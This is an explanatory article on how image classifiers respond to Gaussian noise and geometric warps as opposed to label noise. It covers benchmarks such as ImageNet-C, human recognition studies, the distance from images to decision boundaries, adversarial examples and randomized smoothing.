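# Image Classifiers under Warps and Gaussian Noise, and How These Differ from Label Noise

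## Damaged images and wrong labels

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list, such as which of the ten digits somebody wrote or which animal is in a photograph. Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, which learn from examples, each a picture paired with a label that names its class. Input corruption damages the picture but leaves the label correct, as when a camera tilts or works in poor light. Label noise is a wrong label on an undamaged picture, as when an annotator types 1 for a 7. People often call both "noisy data", although input corruption changes the network's input and label noise changes the answer it is trained to give.

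### From pixels to a class

A greyscale image is a grid of brightness values, one per pixel. MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits that serves as the field's standard small test bed, comes with 60,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing, each 28 pixels wide and 28 high, as *Probabilistic image generation conditioned on an optical latent code* (2026) describes it. In the usual scaling 0 is black and 1 is white, and the digit is bright on a dark ground. Read row by row, the grid becomes a vector x of d = 28 × 28 = 784 numbers. That vector is all the classifier gets. (A colour photograph has three numbers per pixel and otherwise works the same way.)

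The classifier is a function h that turns x into K scores z₁ to z_K, one per class, and predicts the class with the highest score. In a neural network, h contains many adjustable values, called weights. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, a measure of how wrong the network is. The standard loss is cross-entropy, which Lemire Paquin, Chaib-Draa and Giguère (2026), in *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks*, write as −log p_y, where y is the label and p_y is the probability the network gives to y. The softmax function computes these probabilities by turning the scores into positive numbers that sum to one: p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j). The loss is about 0.1 if the network gives the labelled class a probability of 0.9, and about 4.6 if it gives it 0.01.

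Gradient descent then lowers the loss in small steps. At each step, the training program computes how a small increase in each weight would change the loss on a handful of examples, then moves every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. One full pass through the training set is an epoch, and training usually takes many. With cross-entropy, the derivative of the loss with respect to a score is p_k − 1 for the labelled class and p_k for every other class, so each step pushes the labelled class's score up and all the others down. The label only selects which score goes up, while the image determines the current scores and which weights change.

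Accuracy is the share of images that a classifier labels correctly, measured on held-out images, which were not used in training. A network with enough weights can memorise its training examples individually, including those with false labels, without learning a rule that works on new images. Accuracy on the training set cannot reveal this memorisation. Clean accuracy is accuracy on undamaged held-out images.

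### Gaussian noise

Additive Gaussian noise replaces an image x, such as a handwritten 7 correctly labeled 7, with x + δ, where δ is a vector of d random numbers drawn from N(0, σ²I). Each entry of δ follows a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ, and the entries are independent because the identity matrix I has zeros off its diagonal. At σ = 0.3, about two thirds of the pixels change by less than 0.3 and about 95% by less than 0.6. A background pixel might rise from 0 to 0.21 while a pixel in the stroke falls from 0.95 to 0.62.

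The result is a 7 under a layer of grain. Every brightness value has changed, but the digit hasn't moved and its label is still 7. The total change δ is large, with a length typically close to σ√d, or 8.4 at σ = 0.3, but it has no preferred direction, so it doesn't push the 7 towards a 1 in particular. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) report in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* that real cameras produce something similar in low light.

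Experiments often depart from the formula in small ways. Image files hold only a limited range of values, so software commonly clips the noisy pixel values to between 0 and 1, which makes the noise lopsided. On a black background, the negative half of the draws becomes 0, and at σ = 0.3 the background brightens by 0.12 on average. Hendrycks and Dietterich also save their corrupted images as lightly compressed JPEG files, which, they note, adds a little compression damage to each noisy image.

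*Neural networks become centroid classifiers when trained on heavily corrupted inputs* (Tahmassebpur, Bhuiyan and colleagues, 2026) departs further from x + δ, using "additive noise" to mean (1 − p)x + pξ, where ξ is a random vector and p is a number between 0 and 1. The picture fades as p grows and is gone at p = 1, whereas x + δ keeps it at full strength for any σ. If ξ is Gaussian with mean zero, dividing the mixture by 1 − p gives x plus p/(1 − p) times ξ. Apart from overall brightness, p = 0.5 therefore corresponds to a σ equal to the standard deviation of ξ, and p = 0.9 to a σ nine times as large. The paper also uses replacement noise, which replaces each pixel, with probability p, by a random number between 0 and 1.

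### Warps

A warp moves the parts of a picture without changing their brightness. Let u be a pixel's column and row, counted from a pixel near the middle. An affine warp moves whatever is at u to u′ = Au + t, where A is a 2×2 matrix and t is a shift. If A is the identity, the picture only slides. If A has the rows (cos θ, −sin θ) and (sin θ, cos θ), the picture rotates by θ. The rows (s, 0) and (0, s) scale it by s, and the rows (1, k) and (0, 1) shear it, which slants vertical strokes and keeps horizontal ones horizontal. Multiplying such matrices combines their effects.

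Software runs the calculation backwards. For each pixel u′ of the new image, it computes the point A⁻¹(u′ − t) in the old image and copies the brightness there. That point rarely falls exactly on a pixel. When the 7 is turned by 15 degrees, the new pixel at (10, 0) takes its brightness from (9.66, −2.59), which lies between four old pixels. Bilinear interpolation averages those four, giving nearer pixels more weight, and here the weights are about 39, 27, 20 and 14 percent. Near the corners, the computed point may fall outside the old image, so the software needs a rule for filling the gap. Black is a natural fill for MNIST because its images have a black background. In a photograph, black fill leaves dark wedges that unwarped photographs don't have, so some programs repeat the edge pixels instead.

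The tilted 7 has clean strokes on a clean background, and its label is still 7. Its 784 pixel values have changed a good deal, though, because pixels along the old stroke are now dark and some of their neighbours are bright. A warp involves much less randomness than Gaussian noise, because six numbers (four in A and two in t) determine the whole change, while δ takes 784 independent draws. With black filling, the warped image can be written as Wx, where W is a 784 × 784 matrix with at most four non-zero entries in each row. A shift by whole pixels that keeps the digit inside the frame is reversible. Other warps lose information, because interpolation blurs fine detail and anything moved outside the frame is cut off.

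Some warps are not affine. The elastic transformations in Hendrycks and Dietterich's collection stretch or contract small regions of the image separately, which no single matrix can describe. Two 2026 papers also use the name MNIST-C for different test sets. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) uses it for a set of damaged digits whose geometric corruptions are rotation, shear, translation and scaling, the components of an affine warp, and whose noise types do not include Gaussian noise. *RECAP* (2026) uses it for a set that has Gaussian noise and an elastic transformation but no rotation or shear. MNIST-C scores from different papers may therefore not be comparable.

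### Wrong labels

Symmetric label noise leaves all 784 pixel values of the 7 unchanged but may change its label. The label stays the same with probability 1 − η, and with probability η one of the other K − 1 classes replaces it, each equally likely. *Robust Flow Matching under Target Corruption and Label Noise* (2026) uses the same protocol. At η = 0.4 with ten classes, the 7 keeps its label with probability 0.6 and gets each of the other nine labels with probability 0.044. These probabilities don't depend on the image, whereas a human annotator would mistake a 7 for a 1 far more readily than for an 8. Asymmetric label noise, which moves labels between similar classes, is meant to imitate such mistakes. Symmetric noise is simpler, and theorists have used it for a long time. *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise* (2015) traces the two-class version to work by Angluin and Laird in 1988.

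A stated noise rate can mean either the share of labels that were redrawn or the share that are wrong. Some authors pick a share p of the examples and redraw their labels uniformly from all K classes, including the true one. Some of the redrawn labels are correct by chance, so the share of wrong labels is η = (K − 1)p/K, as Lemire Paquin and colleagues derive. With ten classes, redrawing half the labels makes 45% of all labels wrong. *A Survey on Deep Learning with Noisy Labels* (2020) calls the noise "symm-inc" when the draw includes the true class and "symm-exc" when it excludes it.

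The distinction matters most at high noise levels. In *Induction of Decision Trees* (1986), a founding paper on classifiers that work through a branching series of questions, Quinlan redraws noisy values from all possible values. He explains in a footnote that if a quantity has only two values and noise always substitutes the wrong one, 100% noise inverts the quantity and no information is lost. For labels, under the definition with η, all information is lost when η = (K − 1)/K, which is 0.9 for ten classes, because every class is then equally likely to appear. Above that, the true class is the least likely label, so the labels carry information again.

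### Before or after training

Damage can affect a classifier during training or at test time. Test-time corruption damages only the images used to evaluate the classifier, after training has fixed its weights. Hendrycks and Dietterich measure performance as the probability that f(c(x)) = y, averaged over a set of corruptions c, where f(x) is the classifier's answer for image x and y is the image's original label. Their ImageNet-C applies 15 types of damage, each at five strengths, to photographs from ImageNet, a large collection with 1,000 classes. It is meant for testing networks that never trained on such damage. The score averages over random damage, whereas adversarial robustness concerns an adversary who searches for the one small change that fools a given network.

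Training-time corruption changes the network's weights because the network learns from the damaged examples. The test images may be clean or damaged too. Quinlan tested trees built from either corrupted or clean data on corrupted objects, among other combinations. Tahmassebpur and colleagues set the levels of training and test damage independently.

Label noise affects a classifier only during training. A wrong label on a test image can't change the classifier's prediction, because the classifier never receives that label, but it does distort the measured accuracy. If a fraction η of the test labels is wrong, a perfect classifier will have a measured accuracy of 1 − η.

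### Damage drawn once and damage drawn afresh

An experimenter can corrupt the training set once and use the saved copy for every epoch, or have the training program apply new random damage each time it loads an image. Tahmassebpur and colleagues use the first method in some of their experiments, training several networks on each fixed noisy set. The optical recogniser in *Probabilistic image generation conditioned on an optical latent code* is trained with the second method. It learns from digits that the program rotates by up to 5 degrees, rescales by up to 5% and shifts, with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.05 on the camera signal. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images in the same format, the damage increases from zero to full strength between epochs 20 and 40, so the program must generate it during training. Random alteration of this kind, with the original labels kept, is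 called data augmentation.

Over 20 epochs on MNIST, a network sees 1.2 million different damaged images if the damage is redrawn every epoch, but only 60,000, each 20 times, if the damaged images are generated once and stored. Because the noise in a stored image stays the same, the network can learn to recognise individual training images by their noise, which it cannot do when the noise changes every epoch.

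The difference between redrawn and stored noise is larger for labels than for images. Suppose η = 0.4. If the program redrew labels at each epoch, every image would carry its true label in about 12 of 20 epochs, more often than any other label. With stored noise, 40% of the images carry the same false label in all 20. Label errors in real collections are stored noise, because an annotator's mistake stays in the file.

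### Older names

The distinction between damaged inputs and damaged labels is older than modern neural networks. In 1986, Quinlan described noise as non-systematic error in either the values of an object's attributes (its recorded properties) or its class information. Yang, Wu and Zhu (2004) name "attribute noise" and "class noise" as the two general types. *Distance and Similarity Measures Effect on the Performance of K-Nearest Neighbor Classifier* (Prasath, Abu Alfeilat and colleagues, 2017) takes this classification from a 2004 article by Zhu and Wu, who also measured the effects of attribute noise. Pixels are attributes in this sense, so attribute noise in images is input corruption, and class noise is label noise.

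Work on attribute noise usually assumes that changing the attributes does not change the class. Petety, Tripathi and Hemachandra (2019) state this assumption explicitly in *Attribute noise robust binary classification*. It holds for the recorded label, because only the attributes are altered. Whether a damaged picture of a 7 still shows a 7 depends on how much damage there is.

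## When a corrupted image still shows its class

The same kind of corruption can be light or heavy, so knowing the kind isn't enough to tell whether an image still shows its class. The probability of the original class given the corrupted image can measure how strongly the image still indicates that class.

### Three outcomes

If x̃ is the damaged image and y is the class of the original, then P(y = k | x̃) is the probability that the original belonged to class k, given the damaged image. If we randomly damaged a huge number of originals, this would be the share of results identical to x̃ that came from class k. By Bayes' rule, this share is proportional to how common class k is, multiplied by how often damaged images of class k come out as x̃.

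A corruption is label-preserving for an image if the original class is still clearly the most probable one. It is label-erasing if the corrupted image x̃ fits every class about equally well, so that the class probabilities roughly match how common each class is. It is label-changing if another class is now the most probable. For example, the corruption of a 7 is label-preserving if 7 still has probability 0.97, label-erasing if each of the ten digits has probability 0.1, and label-changing if 1 has probability 0.9. These categories have no sharp borders, and an image with probability 0.5 for 7 and 0.45 for 1 falls between them.

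The best possible classifier picks the most probable class given the corrupted image x̃. Its error rate is the average of 1 − max_k P(y = k | x̃), and no amount of training can get a classifier below that rate on images corrupted in this way.

Nobody knows these probabilities for photographs, so researchers usually let an "oracle", which in practice is a group of people, decide what an image shows. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) calls a change to an image semantic if the oracle then assigns it a different class, and nuisance if the class stays the same. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) adds a "garbage class" for images that people cannot label at all. The oracle can then label a damaged 7 as a 7, as garbage or as another digit, and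 these labels correspond to preservation, erasure and change. A single label per image doesn't show how uncertain the class is, as the probabilities would.

### Gaussian noise between two classes

An example with two artificial classes shows exactly how noise goes from preserving an image's class towards erasing it. Images of classes A and B are normally distributed around the points μ and −μ respectively, with variance 1 in every direction. The classes are equally common, and μ has length 2, so the centres are 4 apart. The best rule for a clean image x is to choose the class with the closer centre, which is A if μ·x is positive and B if it is negative. This rule fails when an image lies more than 2 standard deviations from its own centre in the direction of the other. That happens with probability Φ(−2), or 2.3%, where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z.

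Noise with standard deviation σ spreads both classes out but leaves their centres in place. Variances of independent random numbers add up, so the variance in every direction becomes 1 + σ². Dividing one normal density by the other gives the odds of A against B:

P(A | x̃) / P(B | x̃) = exp(2μ·x̃ / (1 + σ²))

The odds are above one exactly when μ·x̃ is positive, whatever σ is. The best rule for noisy images is therefore the same as for clean ones, but it fails more often. Each centre is still 2 from the boundary, while the spread has grown to √(1 + σ²), so the lowest achievable error is

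Φ(−2 / √(1 + σ²)).

The error rate is 2.3% at σ = 0, 7.9% at σ = 1, 26% at σ = 3 and 42% at σ = 10, and it approaches the 50% of random guessing as σ grows. The class of a single image also becomes less certain. An image exactly at μ belongs to A with probability 0.9997 without noise, 0.98 at σ = 1, 0.69 at σ = 3 and 0.52 at σ = 10.

Under mild noise (σ = 1), the class stays clear for most images, but 7.9% end up on the wrong side of the boundary, where they look more like the other class. The distance between the classes matters as much as the noise. With σ fixed at 1, the lowest possible error is 24% if μ has length 1 and 0.2% if it has length 4.

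The best rule stays the same as noise increases because the two classes are equally common and equally spread out. If 90% of images belonged to A instead, the boundary would lie 0.55 from the midpoint on B's side without noise, and 5.5 from it at σ = 3, far beyond B's centre at 2. At σ = 3, the best rule would label nearly every image A and correctly label only about 13% of the B images. As the image becomes less informative, the best guess depends more on how common each class is.

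The size of a change does not reliably predict whether it alters an image's class. In 784 dimensions, noise with σ = 1 typically has a length of about 28, seven times the distance between the centres, but only its component along μ affects the class, and that component has a standard deviation of 1. Subtracting 2μ is a change of length 4, and it moves the centre of A exactly onto the centre of B. Tramèr and colleagues show the same contrast with a photograph of a goldfinch, in which they replace the bird with a pineapple. When they instead add random noise of the same length as that change to the original, the bird is still visible.

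### A warp that acts like wrong labels

A warp can change an image's class without losing any information. A 6 turned by 180 degrees looks like a 9, but the turn only reverses the order of the 784 pixel values in a 28 × 28 image, and a second half-turn restores the original image.

Suppose that 6s and 9s are exact half-turns of each other, that each shape of 6 is as common as its upside-down copy is among the 9s, and that the data contain only these two digits in equal numbers. One experimenter turns each image by 180 degrees with probability q and keeps its label. Another leaves every image alone and switches each label with probability q. Their data have the same composition:

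| Picture looks like | Recorded label | Share of examples | Origin with half-turns | Origin with label noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | (1 − q)/2 | 6 left upright | 6 with label kept |
| 6 | 9 | q/2 | 9 turned over | 6 with label switched |
| 9 | 9 | (1 − q)/2 | 9 left upright | 9 with label kept |
| 9 | 6 | q/2 | 6 turned over | 9 with label switched |

The match holds for every individual shape, so the joint distribution of image and label is identical in the two data sets. Nothing in the data distinguishes input corruption from label noise here, so training on either set will produce the same classifier, apart from chance differences.

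For q below 1/2, the best rule is to read the digits as usual, which matches the recorded label with probability 1 − q. At q = 1/2, the picture carries no information about the label. Above 1/2, the best rule is the reverse, labeling whatever looks like a 6 as a 9 and vice versa. At q = 1, this reversed rule is always right, as in Quinlan's two-valued case.

P(y = k | x̃) also depends on how often the damage occurs. At q = 0.1, an upside-down 6 counts as a label change, because 90% of the pictures that look like it are real 9s. At q = 0.9, the same picture most probably started as a 6. A classifier trained on upright digits has no information about q and predicts 9 in both cases.

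Real digits only approximate this. Many people write the 9 with a straight stem and the 6 with a curved one, so an upside-down 9 can often be told apart from a 6. The equivalence also fails when all ten digits are included. A half-turn leaves a 0 or an 8 nearly unchanged and makes a 4 look like a lower-case h, which isn't a digit, whereas symmetric label noise affects all ten classes alike. Large random rotations used as data augmentation can therefore harm some classes but not others.

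### The same damage in different tasks

If the list of classes included letters as well as digits, turning the 4 over would change its label too. Whether a warp changes the label depends on which classes are on the list. A mirrored photograph of a cat still shows a cat, and a mirrored A is still an A, but a mirrored b is a d. A mirrored R matches no other Latin letter, so a reader can still identify it, but if the list includes Cyrillic, it becomes a Я. Mirroring almost never changes the label of a photograph of an object, and Hendrycks and Dietterich allow it, along with cropping, as standard augmentation for networks tested on ImageNet-C.

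Cropping is riskier because it can remove the labeled object. If a crop cuts the dog out of a beach photograph, leaving only sand and sea, the picture no longer identifies one class, though a beach still makes a dog more likely than a polar bear. If the crop keeps a ball and "ball" is one of the classes, the correct label changes to "ball". Jacobsen and colleagues give translation and occlusion as examples of nuisance changes, but by their definition this is true only while the oracle can still find the object, so one has to judge each resulting image rather than the operation in general.

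A photo of a cat still shows a cat after a 15-degree rotation, but the same rotation can change the correct label for a photo of a pressure gauge. Suppose the task is to name the nearest whole bar on an unmarked dial whose pointer sweeps 270 degrees between 0 and 10 bar. Each bar takes up 27 degrees, so the rotation moves the pointer by more than half a bar and changes the correct answer for over half of all readings. If the dial has printed numbers that turn with the pointer, a careful reader can still get the right value, but a classifier that relies on the pointer's angle cannot.

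Whether a corrupted image still shows its class also depends on how specific the classes are. ImageNet has over a hundred classes for dog breeds, and noise that hides the texture of the coat may make the breed impossible to identify while the image still clearly shows a dog. In some tasks, the label describes the corruption itself. *DistortBench* (2026) tests whether models that handle both images and text can name the type of distortion in a picture and rate its severity on a five-step scale. The correct answer therefore depends on details such as the strength of the blur, not on whether the picture shows a dog or a cat.

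### Scoring against the original label

Most robustness benchmarks, including ImageNet-C, treat an image's original label as correct however severe the damage. This means nobody has to recheck the damaged images, and the label is usually still right when the damage is light. Hendrycks and Dietterich write that Gaussian noise can be "benign or destructive" depending on its severity, and that fog often hides an object's class more than a change in brightness does. To account for these differences, they add up a network's errors over the five severities and divide by the errors of AlexNet, an older network. This makes results on easy and hard corruptions comparable, but it doesn't show how many of the errors were avoidable.

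Suppose, for example, that the highest of five severities completely hides the object in 20% of the images, and the lower four hide it in none. A classifier that gets every recoverable image right would then score about 80% at the highest severity and 96% on average across all five. Two classifiers tested on the same images would have the same maximum score, so their ranking may still be fair. But the gap between a classifier's score and 100% would no longer measure how much it could improve.

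*SWORDBENCH* (Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026), a recent benchmark, leaves out ImageNet-C images at severity 5, the highest level, on the ground that the corruption often obscures the object and makes classification impractical. The benchmark tests steering, which removes a concept from a network's internal description of an image by subtracting one direction from it. It uses ImageNet-C because each corrupted image has an undamaged twin for comparison, and it runs the steering tests on noise at severity 4. The paper supports the exclusion with example images and with results from CLIP, a widely used image-and-text network whose accuracy drops most at severity 5. It doesn't count how many objects have become unrecognisable, and a drop in accuracy can't establish the number, because a network may fail on an image that still shows its class. Since the object is often but not always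 obscured at severity 5, leaving out the whole level also discards some usable images.

Asking people about each image is more precise. *ImageNet-D* (2024) is a set of synthetic photographs with unusual backgrounds, textures and materials. Paid workers saw each picture with the name and definition of the intended object and answered whether they could recognise the object. Because they were told what to look for, they may have recognised a chair, for example, in a picture where they could not have named it unprompted.

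For some images, the fixed label is a poor standard even at severity zero, before any corruption is applied. *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022) analyzes the remaining mistakes on ImageNet and includes a panel's review of a strong classifier's errors. The panel found images where the classifier was right and the recorded label was wrong, as well as objects that could plausibly belong to two classes.

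### What people recognise in noise

In *Comparing deep neural networks against humans*, Geirhos, Janssen and colleagues (2017) measured how well people recognize noisy images. They showed five observers photographs from 16 everyday categories, such as bear, bottle and truck. Each photograph appeared for 200 milliseconds, followed by a burst of unrelated noise to cut off further visual processing. The observer then had 1.5 seconds to click on a category. Guessing would be right 6.25% of the time.

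The noise in this experiment was uniform, not Gaussian. The experimenters converted each photograph to greyscale, reduced its contrast to 30%, and added a random number between −w and w to each pixel. This noise has a standard deviation of w/√3. Because the lower contrast also weakens the image, the equivalent σ at full contrast is w/(0.3√3), or about 0.67 for w = 0.35. The middle column of the table gives this equivalent σ, ignoring clipping.

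| Noise width w | Equivalent σ at full contrast | Human accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 80.5% |
| 0.10 | 0.19 | 75.1% |
| 0.35 | 0.67 | 45.6% |
| 0.60 | 1.15 | 16.8% |

Human accuracy falls gradually and is still above chance at the bottom of the table. People scored 80.5% even without noise, so some of their errors come from the short viewing time and the grey, low-contrast pictures. The networks, which date from 2012 to 2015 and had not been trained on noise, did far worse on noisy images. VGG-16 fell from 89.9% to 44.0% at w = 0.10. At w = 0.35, AlexNet answered "bottle" for 92% of all images. If the class were gone, a classifier that used the probabilities correctly would spread its guesses over the 16 equally common categories. People were still right almost half the time at that noise level, so the networks were failing on images that still showed their class. *Are Deep Neural Networks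 Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (2023) looks back at a noise level at which people were 50 to 60% correct and all the networks tested were close to chance.

Networks can classify some corrupted images more accurately than people can. In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, an extended version of the study, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) trained ResNet-50 networks on various distortions. Networks trained on eight other distortions got only 11 to 14% right on a type of noise left out of their training. Networks trained on that noise got more than 70% right, and on uniform noise they beat the human observers. The noisy images must therefore still have contained information about their class.

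Any recogniser's accuracy is a lower bound on what an image still reveals, because high accuracy proves that the class is still recoverable but low accuracy, by people or by networks, doesn't prove that it is lost. This matters when judging whether images at ImageNet-C's severity 5 still show their class, since an object too obscured for a person to recognise may be recoverable by a network trained on that kind of corruption.

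### Models that ignore a change of class

Robustness research mostly looks for cases where a classifier's prediction changes although the image's class has not. Jacobsen and colleagues use the term excessive invariance for the opposite error, where the prediction stays the same although the class has changed. They demonstrated it with a network that can be run in reverse to reconstruct an input image exactly from its output. The output contains one score per class, which determines the prediction, and many other numbers that the prediction ignores. The researchers combined the class scores from one image with the other numbers from a second image and ran the network in reverse. The resulting picture looked like the second image, but the network gave it exactly the class probabilities of the first. This worked for MNIST digits and for ImageNet photographs, on a network about as accurate as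 common designs of the time. A search for matching scores produced similar pictures for ResNet-152, an ordinary network that can't be run in reverse.

They trace part of the problem to cross-entropy loss, which rewards a network for using any feature that predicts the label on the training images. Once a few features predict the label well, the loss doesn't push the network to use the other features that identify a digit as a 3, so those can change without affecting the network's answer.

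Adversarial training typically requires a network to give the same answer for every change to an image below some limit ε, on the assumption that changes this small preserve the label. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) reports that networks trained this way are more likely than ordinary ones to miss a change of class.

Tramèr and colleagues checked the assumption on MNIST. For each digit, their program found the most similar training image of another class, allowing for small shifts and rotations, and copied parts of the difference into the digit. An attempt succeeded if more than 70% of the human judges agreed on a new label. This happened for 21% of the digits when each pixel could change by up to 0.3, and for 37% when the limit was 0.4. When people designed the changes by hand, the rate at 0.4 was 88%. Gaussian noise with σ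 = 0.3 changes about 18% of the pixels by more than 0.4 before clipping, but those changes aren't chosen to make the image look like another digit.

One network in the test was mathematically guaranteed to give the original label for 87% of the test images under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. On the altered digits, it agreed with the human judges 60% of the time when the program had made the changes and 12% of the time when people had. The guarantee held, but the network was often giving labels that people no longer considered correct. A benchmark that scores against the original label would have marked those answers as right.

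These percentages describe networks from 2020, but a theorem in the same paper applies to any classifier. Suppose that, under some distance measure, every image is closer to all images of its own class than to any image of another class. With one labelled example per class, one could then label every new image correctly by finding the nearest example. Constructing such a measure is therefore as hard as solving the classification task, and ordinary pixel distance is far from meeting this condition.

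## Gaussian noise and a trained classifier

Training on undamaged images fixes a classifier's weights and therefore the boundary between any two classes, the set of points where both have the same score. Noise added at test time moves an image but not the boundary. The prediction changes if the image ends up on the other side, so the effect of noise depends on how far the image started from the boundary. For a linear classifier, this distance determines the error rate exactly.

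### The error rate of a linear classifier

A linear classifier for two classes A and B computes a score, s(x) = w·x + b, where w holds one weight per pixel value and b is a constant. It predicts A if the score is positive and B if it is negative. The boundary s(x) = 0 is flat, and its distance from an image x is r = |s(x)| / ‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the length of w.

Suppose x shows class A and the classifier gets it right. Gaussian noise δ changes the score by w·δ, a weighted sum of independent normal numbers with mean zero and standard deviation σ‖w‖. The classifier makes a mistake when this sum falls below −s(x). Dividing by σ‖w‖ turns the sum into a standard normal variable and the threshold into −r/σ, so the error rate is

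Φ(−r/σ).

The formula does not include the number of pixels because only the component of the noise perpendicular to the boundary matters, as in the earlier example of two normally distributed classes.

An image 0.233 from the boundary has an error rate of 1% at σ = 0.1, 12% at σ = 0.2, 28% at σ = 0.4 and 41% at σ = 1. At σ = 0.1, an image 0.5 from the boundary almost never fails, whereas one 0.05 away fails 31% of the time. Test accuracy averages over images at many distances, so it starts to drop once σ is comparable to the distances of the closest images. In the two-class example, averaging Φ(−r/σ) over a whole class gives Φ(−2 / √(1 + σ²)), which is the lowest achievable error because that example uses the best possible boundary. A trained classifier's boundary may pass closer to the images than necessary.

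One reason is that clean training images leave some weights undetermined. In a linear classifier, the derivative of the loss with respect to a weight is proportional to the value of that weight's pixel. If a pixel at the edge of the frame is black (0) in every training image, plain gradient descent leaves its weight at the random starting value. The weight has no effect on clean images but multiplies any noise in that pixel. Suppose an image's score is 0.5 and the trained weights have length 1. With those weights alone, the image is 0.5 from the boundary and the error rate at σ = 0.2 is 0.6%. If the untrained weights also have length 1, ‖w‖ grows to √2, the distance shrinks to 0.35 and the error rate rises to 3.9%, with no change in clean accuracy.

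Noise with mean zero also doesn't keep a mean of zero inside a deep network. Many networks use a unit that passes on its input if it is positive and outputs 0 otherwise. If the clean input is 0, noise pushes it up as often as down, but the unit cuts off the downward half, so the output rises on average by 0.4 times the standard deviation of the noise reaching the unit. Shifts like this go the same way in every noisy image, which may be part of why AlexNet kept labeling images "bottle" in the noise experiment by Geirhos and colleagues.

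### Random and worst-case changes

The formula can also be solved for the distance to the boundary. If a linear classifier gets a fraction μ of the noisy copies of an image wrong, that distance is −σΦ⁻¹(μ), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) applies this to CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs with 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values each. A 1% error rate at σ = 0.1 puts the boundary 0.23 from the original image, much closer than a typical noisy copy, which is 0.1 × √3,072 = 5.54 away.

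99 out of 100 random changes of length 5.54 leave the prediction unchanged, but a change 24 times shorter alters it if it points straight at the boundary. An image altered in this way is an adversarial example. The difference in length comes from the number of dimensions. If images had only three values, typical noise at σ = 0.1 would have length 0.17, less than the distance to the boundary.

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, ask how far an image must move in a random direction before the prediction changes. The cosine of the angle between a random direction and w is typically about 1/√d, so the distance to the boundary along that direction is about √d times r. The value of √d is 55 for CIFAR-10 and 388 for a colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels. Noise of length r√d has σ = r, which gives an error rate of Φ(−1), or 16%.

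The theorem also covers cases between random and worst-case noise. If an adversary can choose any change within a random subspace of m dimensions, the shortest change that fools the classifier has a length of about r√(d/m). This equals the worst-case length r when m = d, and m = 1 is the random case. An adversary limited to 1% of the dimensions needs a change only about ten times longer than the worst case. The theorem's constants are close to 1 when m is 250 or more, but they are much looser when m = 1 because one random direction can differ a lot from another.

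Neural networks have curved boundaries. Fawzi and colleagues measure the curvature at a given point by the largest ball that fits on either side of the boundary and touches it there. The ball is bigger where the boundary is flatter. They prove that the √d relation holds approximately if even the smallest of these balls is large enough. For random noise on CIFAR-10, its radius must be at least 15,000 times r. At r = 0.23 that is about 3,500, while opposite corners of the space of possible images are only 55 apart. A network's boundary is unlikely to be that flat everywhere. But the relation can hold even when this condition fails, and Fawzi and colleagues report that their estimates were accurate for several networks of the time.

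### How flat the boundaries of networks are

Ford and colleagues compared five networks with the linear formula. Three were CIFAR-10 classifiers, one trained on clean images, one on images with Gaussian noise, and one adversarially. The other two were Inception v3 networks for ImageNet, one trained with noise and one without. For each test image, the researchers found the σ at which the network misclassified 1% of the noisy copies. If the boundary were flat, it would lie 2.33σ from the image. They looked for the nearest actual error with projected gradient descent, which alters an image in small steps that raise the loss while keeping the total change below a limit.

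For most images, the measured distance to an error was close to the linear prediction, so adversarial examples were about as near as the networks' performance in noise implied. The search finds an error but not necessarily the nearest one, so the true distances may be shorter than the measured ones.

Individual images fit less well. At σ = 0.08, one ImageNet network took 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda photograph for a miniature poodle. The formula puts the poodle boundary at 0.246, and the search found a poodle error at 0.189. When the search was free to find any wrong class, however, it found an indri, a kind of lemur, at only 0.024. If that boundary were flat as well, 38% of the noisy copies would cross it. In a CIFAR-10 example, the search found an error at 0.159, about twice the predicted 0.081. (The error rate of 0.21% given for that image would actually predict 0.11.)

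The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network departed most from the formula, with errors farther away than the formula predicted from its performance in noise. Training with noise mostly raised the σ that a network could tolerate, while adversarial training mostly raised the distance to the nearest error. An adversarially trained MNIST network resisted small worst-case changes better than an ordinary network but was no better in noise. Testing a network in noise therefore can't reliably replace searching for adversarial examples.

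Testing with Gaussian noise can still expose defences that don't work. Ford and colleagues tested several published defences, including JPEG compression and reducing the number of brightness levels, and none improved accuracy in Gaussian noise. Earlier work had shown that these defences made errors harder to find by following gradients but did not remove them.

For images that are already noisy, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality removes the need to assume a flat boundary. It implies that if a classifier gets a fraction μ < 1/2 of the noisy copies wrong, at least half of all noisy copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. A flat boundary achieves the greatest possible distance. To keep the typical noisy image at least 0.5 from any error at σ = 0.1, a classifier would need an error rate below Φ(−5), or about 3 in 10 million. The five networks were already close to the theorem's limit on distance,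 so they could not have increased that distance much without making fewer errors in noise.

### Randomized smoothing

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, use the same formula as a guarantee. Their method turns any classifier f into a smoothed classifier g, which adds Gaussian noise to the image many times, runs f on each copy and returns the most frequent answer. If f answers A for a share p > 1/2 of the noisy copies of x, then g answers A for every image within

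σΦ⁻¹(p)

of x.

The proof considers the set of all images that f labels A. Noise centred on x lands in this set with probability p. If the centre moves by a distance ρ, this probability falls the most when the set has a flat edge and the centre moves straight towards it. In this worst case, the edge is σΦ⁻¹(p) from x, so the probability after the move is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ρ/σ). This is above one half when ρ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p), so A is still the majority answer within that distance, whatever the set's shape.

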